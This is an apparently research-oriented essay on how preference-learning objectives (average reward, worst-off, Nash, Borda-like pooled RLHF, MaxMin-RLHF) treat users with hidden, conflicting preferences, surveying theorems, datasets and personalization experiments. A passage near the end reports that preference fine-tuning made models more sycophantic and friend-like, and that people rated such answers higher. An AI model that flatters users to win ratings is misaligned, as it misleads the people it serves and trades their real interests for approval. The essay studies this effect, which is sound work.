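In the theorems on reward-mixing MDPs, the best policy is the one with the highest average reward over the hidden types. A designer could instead maximise the reward of the worst-off type, or follow the majority. When the types' rewards conflict, these objectives can lead to opposite policies, and some take far more episodes to learn than others. A policy that adapts to each user reduces the conflict, but it has to treat all users alike until it has learned something about them.

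### One disagreement under several rules

Suppose a service must answer a common question with X or Y. For 60% of users X is better by 0.1, and for the other 40% Y is better by 1. A majority vote picks X, but Y gives a higher average reward by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Applying the worst-off rule requires more than these differences, because the rule compares the amounts that the types receive. Suppose each type receives 0 from the answer it likes less. A policy that always gives the same answer leaves one type with 0, so the rule ranks always showing X and always showing Y equally. A policy that shows X with probability p gives the majority 0.1p on average and the minority 1 − p. The smaller amount is largest when the two are equal, at p = 10/11. If policies may randomise, the worst-off rule therefore selects one that shows X about 91% of the time, and both types receive about 0.09 on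 average.

The table adds two other rules. The Nash rule maximises the product of the types' rewards, each raised to the power of the type's share. The smallest-loss rule minimises the most that any type loses compared with always getting its favourite answer.

| Rule | Probability of X | Majority receives | Minority receives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
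| Worst-off type | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Nash | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Smallest loss | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

The worst-off rule favours the majority because the majority can never receive more than 0.1. The majority can also never lose more than 0.1, so the smallest-loss rule favours the minority. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) draws the same distinction for a training method that minimises the largest loss of any labelled group. A group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from the best result it could achieve.

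Comparisons between answers don't determine what the worst-off rule should do, because they reveal only differences between rewards. If the majority received 5.1 from X and 5 from Y, its members would make the same choices as before. But the minority would now be worst off under every policy, so the rule would always show Y. The average favours Y by 0.34 both before and after this change. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that if a combined reward ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons, it must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards, up to a constant. This excludes the worst-off and Nash rules. The theorem doesn't cover the smallest-loss rule, because that rule judges an answer partly by the rewards of other answers.

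This is a strong argument for maximising the average when the only data are comparisons, although the learner still needs to know something about who made them. In a reward-mixing MDP, the agent observes the rewards, so the worst-off rule is well defined, provided that a reward of 1 means the same for everyone.

### Adapting to each user

Now suppose each user asks ten such questions in a session, and the agent sees the reward after each answer. It can show Y first, continue with Y if the reward is 1, and switch to X if it is 0. Each minority user then receives a total reward of 10 and each majority user 0.9, an average of 4.54 across all users. An agent that knew the type from the start would average 4.6, and one that always showed Y would average 4.0.

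The objectives now differ only on the first question. Under the worst-off rule, the policy would show X first, which gives the majority 1.0 and the minority 9, an average of 4.2. Using this rule instead of maximising the average lowers the average by 0.34 per session. If the policy could not react to rewards, the average would fall by about 3.1, because the objectives would differ on every question.

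Kwon and colleagues showed that when rewards are never negative, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of what the best adaptive policy earns. In this example, the best memoryless policy earns 4.0 and the best adaptive policy earns 4.54. This is well above the guaranteed half because the minority accounts for most of the reward. But the guarantee covers only the average reward, and always showing Y gives 60% of users nothing.

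A different policy protects every type. At the start of each session, the agent draws one of the M types uniformly at random and treats the user as that type throughout. Each type then receives at least 1/M of what its own best policy would give it, here 0.5 for the majority and 5 for the minority. No adaptive policy can give a type more than its own best policy does, so the worst-off type also receives at least 1/M of the most that any policy could guarantee it.

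Adapting to each person works less well when feedback is noisy, and it doesn't work at all when each person asks only one question and the agent knows nothing else about them. It also fails when an answer affects people other than the one who receives it. For example, a rule for allocating donated kidneys can't give each citizen the allocation they prefer.

Some designers may not want to adapt a policy to each person even where they can. Shirali and colleagues suggest using a single policy where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes objective requirements that no preference can override, with adaptation only in legitimate trade-offs among options that meet them.

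### What pooled preference training maximises

Developers who pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward function are choosing an objective, usually without meaning to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a person's type. They prove that pooled training with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by the voting rule Borda count, where an answer's score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data, in which every pair of answers is equally common, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores.

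With only X and Y, the answer that wins more comparisons gets the higher score. If people always pick the answer they like better, X wins 60% of comparisons, and pooled training favours X even though Y has the higher average reward. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority picks X with probability 0.52 and the minority with probability 0.27. X then wins only 42% of comparisons, and pooled training favours Y, although most people prefer X. The randomness in people's choices reflects how strongly they feel. If the annotators became more consistent, as if all differences in reward had grown by the same factor, the result would switch to X once the majority picked X more than five times in six.

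Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from low-income families. Pooled training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

With more than two answers, Borda count can favour one that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types who read summaries:

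| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries both have an average reward of 4/3, while medium summaries average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two lengths, so they have the highest Borda score. Types A and C each pick medium over short with probability 0.73, which slightly outweighs type B's strong preference for short.

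The Borda score also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Procaccia and colleagues show that adding near-duplicates of an answer can change the fitted rewards substantially. They address this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset.

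Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average reward such methods can lose. They take rewards between 0 and 1 and multiply the difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a factor β, so a larger β means more consistent choices. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the policy it produces, in the worst population. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

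(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so in some populations any method achieves at most 40% of the best average. The loss arises because the probability that someone chooses an option is not proportional to how strongly they prefer it.

Nash learning from human feedback, a voting rule, comes closest to this limit. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other allowed policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is about β/2, the lowest possible, while pooled RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. When training also requires the policy to stay close to the original language model, the distortion of pooled RLHF can grow exponentially with β, while that of Nash learning stays at about β/2. This gives even a developer who cares only about the average a reason to consider majority-style rules, if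 the data are unlabelled comparisons. However, the guarantee is for the worst-case population. With only two answers and no requirement to stay close to the original model, Nash learning and pooled RLHF favour the same answer.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a model trained on pooled comparisons benefits or harms each person exactly as much, on average, as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery picks a random annotator and copies that person's choice. The proof assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, and that the model meets the same mix of questions in use as in training. In the 60/40 example with perfectly consistent choices, the lottery shows X 60% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin.

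The lottery and Borda count use the same fitted rewards differently. Borda count always picks the answer with the highest score, while the lottery chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities given by the fitted rewards. This difference affects whether people have a reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under Borda count, annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under the lottery, nobody gains by lying when choices are perfectly consistent.

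However, Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a lottery over whose preferences to follow can lose almost all of the achievable gain when a few people feel strongly about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. This is consistent with the 1/M guarantee because they measure gains and losses relative to choosing at random, so a person's reward can be negative.

### Training for the worst-off group

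In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the pooled objective with the worst-off rule. They first prove what they call an impossibility result, which is a lower bound on the difference between the policy from pooled RLHF and the best policy for any given group. The bound grows as the group's share of the population shrinks and as its choices differ more from everyone else's.

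The theorem shows that small, distinctive groups do badly under pooled training, but that is not in itself a reason to prefer the worst-off rule to the average. Whenever types disagree, any shared policy, including one trained for the worst-off group, does worse for some group than that group's own best policy would.

Their method has two stages. The first uses a form of EM to sort annotators into groups, assigning each person to the reward model that best explains all their choices. This needs several comparisons from each identified person. The second trains the language model with reinforcement learning, and each update aims to raise the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

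In a small experiment, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because a review can be both, the experiment does not test what happens when improving the result for one group makes it worse for the other.

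A larger experiment used the language model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the annotators. The pooled reward model's accuracy for one group fell from 70% when the groups were equal in size to 42%, worse than guessing, when that group was outnumbered ten to one. The max-min policy's answers beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons judged for one group and 60% of those judged for the other. A policy trained on pooled data achieved 56% and 52% with equal group sizes, and 55% and 45% at ten to one. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users in their clustering data as evenly split between the groups, which makes the equal-sized case the fairest comparison.

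*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that max-min training performs significantly worse when some groups supply much less data than others. It proposes learning traits that the groups share, so that data from large groups improve the reward estimates for small ones. This method outperformed max-min training in almost all of the paper's experiments. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) treats the worst-off rule as the limiting case of a family of rules, so a designer can choose a less extreme one.

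Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious objective that needs no group labels. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, and the developer ranks answers by a score near the bottom of that range. In their dataset, some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the model was not given labels showing which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, and the cautious version of their best model did so 13% of the time. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

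### How the objective affects the number of episodes

EM² can succeed without recovering the types because a policy's average reward depends only on the distribution of episodes it produces. The reward of the worst-off type, however, depends on how rewards are divided among people, which the data may not show.

Suppose a learner shows each visitor one article, once. In one population, half the users click article a with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. In another, everybody clicks it with probability 0.5. Everybody in both populations clicks article b with probability 0.4. The learner can't tell the populations apart, because visitors click a half the time in both. Article a has the higher average click probability in both, but b is better for the worst-off type in the first population and a is better in the second. However many visitors it sees, the learner must lose at least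 0.075 in click probability for the worst-off type in one of the two populations, compared with the best choice for that population.

Longer visits remove this obstacle, but learning the best policy for the worst-off type can still take more visits than learning the best policy for the average. Suppose each visit has two pages, and the site can show the same article on both. Either half the users click article a with probability 1/2 + α and the other half with probability 1/2 − α, or everyone clicks it with probability 1/2. Everyone clicks article b with probability 1/2 − α/2. A learner needs on the order of 1/α² visits to find a policy whose average click rate is within a small fraction of α of the best. To do the same for the worst-off type, it must find out whether users differ, and detecting a gap of 2α between types takes on the order of 1/α⁴ visits. For α = 0.01, these figures are 10,000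 and 100 million, ignoring constants.

In other cases the worst-off rule requires much less searching. In the earlier example with four types, three pages and ten articles per page, maximising the average meant searching 1,000 sequences for the correct one. A policy that shows only wrong articles gives every type 1.5, and no policy gives all four types more. A learner with no data can give each type at least 1.45 by choosing articles at random.

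A small change to this example brings the search back. Suppose the learner knows the correct article for page 3, and the only alternative there is a safe article that everyone clicks with probability 0.4. Two of the four types never click the correct article, so the worst-off rule favours the safe one until the learner knows the rest of the sequence, but if the population is made up of coin flippers, the rule favours the correct article. To tell the two populations apart, the learner must search the 100 combinations of articles for the first two pages, and this search grows exponentially with longer sequences, as before. Changing the objective therefore doesn't remove the exponential growth in general.

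Even when every comparison has a group label, the worst-off rule needs more data if groups differ in size. An error in a small group's estimated reward has little effect on the average but may change which policy looks best for the worst-off. If one group is a tenth the size of the other, it supplies one comparison in eleven. To get a given number of comparisons from that group, the developer then needs eleven times as many in total.

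These calculations are for particular populations, and the proven guarantees for EM² and LMDP-OMLE cover only the average. For two equally common types, the 2021 method can recover the types with on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes. The two-page example requires the same order of episodes for the worst-off rule. It appears to be an open question how many episodes that rule needs for larger M when the types are identifiable.

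### Small groups and small stakes

Critics of maximising the average object that it can leave a small group much worse off. If 95% of users gain 0.1 from X and 5% gain 1 from Y, X has the higher average, 0.095 against 0.05. But under X, each person in the small group loses ten times as much as each of the other users would lose under Y.

A defender of the average can reply that it counts this loss in full and that a larger total loss to other people outweighs it. In the 60/40 example, the same reasoning protects the minority from a majority vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues also cite the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If a society's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must maximise a weighted sum of their rewards. The theorem does not fix the weights, so a designer can give a vulnerable group more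 weight than its share of the population.

One way to choose the weights is to set a floor, a minimum reward that everyone must receive. The designer then maximises the average reward subject to that floor, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this amounts to giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. In the 95/5 example, suppose the small group must receive at least a quarter of its best reward. The policy then shows Y 25% of the time, and the average falls from 0.095 to 0.084. The designer could get the same policy by raising the small group's weight from 0.05 to 0.095. At that weight X and Y are equally good, so the designer would also have to choose the mix that just meets the floor.

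The opposite objection to the worst-off rule is that it lets one type determine the policy for everyone. Suppose 1% of users in the 60/40 example receive only 0.01 from X and nothing from Y. The rule now shows X 99% of the time, so the 40% who wanted Y receive almost nothing, even though the 1% can gain at most 0.01 from X.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the numbers measure. If they measure how well people's lives go, the 1% are badly off whatever the service does, and an egalitarian would give them first claim on any improvement. If the numbers are low only because these users have little interest in the question, the smallest-loss rule avoids the problem, because a type that can lose at most 0.01 has almost no influence on the result.

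Floors limit this kind of influence without removing it. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied several objectives to the recorded choices of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Pooled training, a lottery over individuals and maximising the average each left some people worse off than random answers would have. Floors prevented losses beyond the chosen level, but the average fell as the floor rose, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

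## How well the worst case describes real users

The lower bounds hold for the hardest population that fits a theorem's assumptions, and few operators will serve exactly that population. A reward-only hard case needs sessions long enough to contain the hidden sequence, feedback only on the answer shown, responses that look unrelated until several occur together, and enough hidden types to produce that pattern. An operator can check the first two conditions in the service's records. The other two depend on what people want, which experiments have only begun to measure.

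### Why the bounds could matter in practice

Many services interact with each person only a few times. Mwai and colleagues contrast a media subscriber, who may get hundreds of recommendations, with a patient, who may try only a handful of treatments. With ten treatments and five trials per patient, there are 100,000 possible treatment sequences, far more than the number of patients in most clinical studies. Conversations with chatbots can be just as short. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM-X* that conversations average 3.4 turns in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from language models.

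Short sessions also make the worst case less severe, because the exponent never exceeds the number of steps. Anonymity is the more serious problem. Kirk and colleagues note that most early preference datasets and some later collections of chatbot conversations lack stable user identifiers, so the learner in effect has one answer per person.

The condition on feedback holds whenever a chatbot shows one answer and the user reacts to it. Datasets usually offer two to four answers, but these may be nearly the same. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four answers to everyday questions from 21 language models. In 60–80% of cases, none of the four leaned towards traditional values or towards economic and physical security. People who want such answers can't choose them, so their choices don't reveal the preference. The theorems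 assume an easier setting, in which the learner can try every action.

It is harder to judge whether people's values show only in combinations of their answers. In a hard case with three answers, no single answer helps to predict another, but any two together help to predict the third. Tastes that depend on context, such as wanting a religious answer about grief and a secular one about medicine, don't meet this condition, because they produce a correlation between two answers, which a learner can find easily. It is hard to think of a natural example that does. Accuracy figures for reward models can't settle the question either, because a pattern the model misses looks like noise.

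The number of types grows very quickly as the description of people's values becomes finer. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, simulated people who each like or dislike 13 features of an answer, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 types. If a type is an ordering of ten treatments, there are more than 3.6 million types. Mwai and colleagues note that when every ordering is possible, knowing the list of orderings hardly helps. With 8,192 types, the parity rule can hide a sequence of 14 actions. But a large M only allows a hard case and doesn't guarantee one, because the bound applies to the worst population with that many types. The 8,192 combinations of independent tastes are much easier to learn, because each taste shows up in pairs of answers.

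### How real services differ from the hard cases

The hard cases depend on exact cancellation. Suppose a site has six pages with ten articles each, and 32 types hide one correct sequence by the parity rule. Discarding the million possible sequences one at a time takes about two million visits. If the cancellation is imperfect, so that users click any two correct articles together with probability 0.30 instead of 0.25, about 700 showings of a pair are enough to detect the difference. Any two pages have 100 combinations of articles, and each visit tests one combination for every pair of pages, so the learner needs roughly 70,000 visits. Adding more pages would hardly change that number.

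Real preferences will almost never cancel exactly, so this is a strong objection to taking the bounds literally. But it weakens as the preferences come closer to cancelling. If the probability were 0.255, the learner would need a hundred times as many visits, about seven million, and trying the sequences one by one would be faster.

Users can also say what they want, while the learner in the theorems sees only states, actions and rewards. If a user's statement before the episode reveals enough about their type, it can make the number of episodes needed polynomial in M. PRISM participants wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI system to behave. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 of them their statements, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

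People's written instructions leave out a lot of what they prefer. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the instructions that PRISM participants had written. Its answers beat generic ones in 61.9% of comparisons, whereas a method that learned from five of a person's choices reached 76.7%. Language models simulating the participants judged the comparisons, so the figures are only a rough guide.

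Another objection is that people's tastes vary along only a few dimensions, such as length or formality. Suppose that each person clicks an article with probability 1/2 plus a weighted sum of J features of the article, and only the weights differ between people. In a hidden sequence of three or more actions, the lists of deviations from the section on why the cost grows, which have one number per type, are orthogonal, because the product of any two averages to zero over the types. The lists span at most J dimensions, so at most J of them can be orthogonal. A hidden sequence can therefore have at most J actions (or two, if J is 1), even with a million types.

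The exponent then stops growing with M, but it may still be large. Six features and ten actions per step, for example, leave a million sequences. The calculation limits only the hard cases built this way, so it doesn't prove that learning is easy. It is also only approximate when choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, because that formula is a nonlinear function of the weighted sum.

The theorems also treat every state as separate, so nothing learned in one helps in another. A reward model built on a language model describes each prompt and answer with a list of numbers. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues give the length of this list as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. Two differently worded questions about grief get similar lists, so the model can apply what it learned from one to the other, and S × A greatly overstates how much it has to learn. But this works only if similar prompts bring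 similar responses, so it doesn't help when a hidden sequence consists of unrelated answers.

The parity rule still hides a gain large enough to notice, even if the reward-only bound with √M in the exponent applies only at an ε too small to matter.

Together, the objections make an extremely hard population unlikely, but they don't show that an ordinary service has enough linked answers to learn how its users differ.

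### Datasets that record who answered

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced the first large collection of this kind. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants came from 75 countries and included samples matched to the UK and US censuses. Each rating is linked to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile of the person who gave it. Zhang and colleagues at Meta built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, which covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table gives their comparison of it with PRISM and HH, an earlier dataset of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness.

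| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Records who made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

The difference between 19 and 67 comparisons per person is important for recognising types. Suppose two types differ by 0.5 in how likely they are to pick the first answer of every pair. The bound for separated types then limits the chance of naming the wrong type to 21% after 19 comparisons and 0.05% after 67. If the types differ by only 0.2, the bound is still 53% after 67 comparisons, a guarantee no better than tossing a coin. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses 200 people from Community Alignment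 with a median of 225 pairs each, and cautions that a failure to find structure in PRISM could simply reflect having less data per person.

Whether people judge the same answers also matters. In PRISM, almost everyone wrote their own prompts, so two people's choices may differ because they asked about different things. In Community Alignment, many people judge the same answers. Fang and colleagues list four other datasets with several judgements per pair (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM) and report that the judges disagree on a substantial fraction of the pairs. Standard training replaces these split votes with the majority's choice.

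Zhang and colleagues also surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the four to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. The main dimensions were traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. In every country, people's average scores formed a single cluster around the middle but spread widely in all directions. The models' English answers covered a range that included only 41% of the participants.

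That spread doesn't by itself prove that people have stable types. If the prompts divide evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on each dimension is based on about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three written answers would often score well away from the middle, because such scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the spread could come from people who resemble the coin flippers of earlier sections. To separate them from people with firm values, an analyst would have to check whether a person's choices on some prompts predict their choices on others.

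The same study tested a simple remedy for answers that are too similar. The researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. They then trained models towards each value in turn, using PRISM prompts. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat the original model in about 70–90% of comparisons, while those fine-tuned on ordinary answers won about half, as expected by chance. A language model supplied all the preference labels and also judged the results. The experiment shows that varied answers let a model learn a known value, but it did not test whether a learner can discover several hidden types.

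### How many groups or dimensions people need

Shenfeld and colleagues came closest to measuring the number of dimensions. They learn J shared base reward functions from data and write each person's reward as a weighted sum of them. With 40 answers per person, predictions improved as J rose to about six and changed little after that.

The estimate of six dimensions is encouraging, but it comes from simulated people. The method needs many judgements of the same pair of answers, which PRISM lacks, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the participants and produce 50 judgements per prompt. Kirk and colleagues later compared real PRISM participants with GPT-4o simulations of them. The simulated users' conversations were much more alike than the real ones and often turned to standard policy debates. Real people may therefore differ along more than six dimensions. Weak dimensions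 are also easy to miss with only 40 answers from each person.

*P-GenRM* (2026) gives figures for groups instead of dimensions. Its reward model, which writes out its reasoning, sorts users into prototypes, each representing people with similar preferences. The model predicted 65.3% of choices in PRISM correctly without prototypes, 67.5% with 50 and 67.2% with 125. The difference between 50 and 125 prototypes is well within the margin of error. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, 50 prototypes also gave the best result, but the gain of 1.6 points over using none was no larger than the margin of error.

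The number of groups that predicts best, 50, is not necessarily M. It depends on how much data there is for each group, and it may be too low because people in the same group can differ in ways the model has missed. The best-fitting number can also be too high. In experiments by Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the simulated people differed in exactly 13 tastes, yet the model worked reliably only when it learned 32 or more features.

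### How much personal data a model needs

When a model has already learned the shared dimensions, a few answers are often enough to estimate where a new person falls on them. Barreto and colleagues trained on about 61,000 comparisons, then predicted the choices of 500 new simulated people with about 70% accuracy from ten examples each. With 30 examples, the personalised model clearly beat a pooled one when tastes varied widely, but its advantage shrank as tastes became more alike. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, five answers were enough to beat a pooled model, while training a separate model for each person took about 25 times as much data as their method. *P-GenRM* reports an accuracy of 59.8% with one preference pair per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four.

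These numbers leave out the cost of learning the shared dimensions in the first place, which is where the exponential bounds apply. Barreto and colleagues studied part of that cost. They bound the difference between a reward model's average error on the training data and its average error on new people. For m people with n comparisons each, and a fixed model whose error on any comparison lies between 0 and 1, the difference is with probability 1 − δ at most

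(1 / 3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18 · g · m · (V_within / n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within is how much the error varies across one person's comparisons, and V_between is how much the average error varies from person to person. Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. For 1,000 people with 20 comparisons each, the bound is 0.011. Unlimited comparisons from the same people would lower it only to 0.010, but 20,000 people with one comparison each would lower it to 0.004.

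The formula only measures how well the training data represent the population, so it does not contradict the advice to collect several answers from each person. Single answers can let a designer judge a model accurately even if the model cannot tell people apart. A designer who wants to adapt to individuals needs many people and several linked answers from each. The bound also covers only comparisons drawn in the same way as the training data, so it gives no guarantee for a policy that avoids the search that makes the hard cases difficult by picking its own answers.

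Experiments with real people are rarer, and their results are more modest. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons, and tested those weights on 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The test did not include a pooled model, so part of the gain could come from changes that nearly everyone likes.

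Kirk and colleagues did include one. Their team, which included researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked with four models without knowing which was which. The models were:

- a standard version of Llama;
- the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together;
- a version trained on the same ratings that also learned a short code for each person;
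- a Llama model that received a description of the person in its prompt.

After one answer from each, people chose the personally trained model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the standard model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. After a full conversation, the difference in how often people ranked the personal and pooled models first was no longer statistically significant. People rated the personal model 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale and said they would pay ten cents more per week for it. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a diverse group, and very little came from adapting to the individual.

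The gap may be small for several reasons. Many choices don't depend on values. In one PRISM example from Liu and colleagues' survey, the question was who the South African president is, and one of the two answers named a former president. The model also had little data per person, a median of 19 comparisons. Kirk and colleagues suggest a third reason, that people who care about different things ask different questions, so a pooled model can adapt to the question without knowing the person. If so, the prompt already partly reveals the hidden type.

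The experiment also raises doubts about the reward itself. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and people gave higher ratings to answers with these traits. A policy that maximises such ratings may not serve people best over months of use, which the experiment didn't measure. The prompted model's result also needs caution, because its answers were the shortest of the four, which explains most of its poor result, and because Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models with simple prompts.

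### Inferring preferences by asking

A system can learn a person's preferences faster if it chooses its questions well. Shenfeld and colleagues' method keeps a range of plausible weights on the base reward functions for each person, and shows the pair of answers for which that range leaves the person's preference most uncertain. If it has established that someone likes short answers but not whether they like formal ones, it shows two short answers that differ in formality. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. The method needs the base reward functions in advance, so it speeds up learning a new person's weights but not learning which reward functions distinguish people.

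Barreto and colleagues gave two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten of a simulated person's choices and asked them to predict the next one. Both did no better than chance, while the trained reward model was right about 70% of the time. Some of the simulated tastes were odd, such as a liking for adverbs, and both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about how current models would do with ordinary human tastes.

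Kirk and colleagues' simulation gives a better idea of how well a description of a real person predicts their preferences. GPT-4o ranked the models for each participant, using the person's background, values, wishes for AI and four conversations. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings from the same session agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time, so even a perfect account of someone's preferences could not have predicted every choice.

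None of these experiments let a language model ask a real person its own questions and then tested what the model had learned, so they don't show how well current models can discover an unstated preference in conversation. People do seem willing to be asked. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, methods that rely on people's explicit judgements or stated preferences scored 74 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that infer preferences from behaviour or background scored 53.

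### A checklist for a deployment

1. **Count linked answers.** Find the median number of responses that the records link to one person, and the number of steps in a session, H. If people give one answer each, add an identifier or a second question before trying to learn types.
2. **Estimate the gain at stake.** If z is the probability that a given person picks X over Y, Barreto and colleagues show that a system that knows the person satisfies them with probability E[max(z, 1 − z)], while a pooled system reaches only max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). The gain can't exceed the minority's share of the vote, so a 90/10 split limits it to 10 points. For a tighter limit, ask some people the same question again after they have had time to forget it. If a share q of them repeat their choice, the first expression lies between q and 1/2 + √((q − 1/2)/2). With a 50/50 vote and q = 0.58, knowing each person would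 raise the success rate from 50% to somewhere between 58% and 70%.
3. **Estimate M or the number of dimensions.** Fit models with one, two, three or more types, and separately with a growing number of shared dimensions. Compare them on people left out of the training data, using a few answers from each person to predict the rest. Treat the best number as the most that the data can support, since the population may have more types.
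4. **Test for separation.** Check whether the two halves of each person's answers point to the same type. If they often don't, the types are too similar or the records too short for clustering.
5. **Look for combinations.** Check whether pairs and triples of answers occur together more or less often than the model predicts. This won't rule out a longer hidden sequence, so the operator has to decide whether a gain of that kind would be worth the search.
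6. **Choose the simplest policy that captures the gain.** The table gives a starting point, though the numbers of answers come mostly from simulations.

| What the checks show | Policy to try first |
|---|---|
| One answer per person, or little to gain | One pooled policy, trained on varied answers from a diverse group |
| Dozens of answers per person, and both halves give the same type | Clustering, with a separate policy for each group |
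| About 5 to 30 answers per person, and a few dimensions predict well | Shared reward features with personal weights |
| Much to gain, but few answers and no clear structure | A pooled policy for now, while the service asks users what they want or links their visits |

7. **Compare the result with the pooled policy on real users.** In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the personal model got 52.7% of the first choices that went to either it or the pooled model. Reliably detecting an advantage that small takes about 2,700 such choices, and the experiment had about 1,200. An operator who can't collect that many should look only for larger gains.
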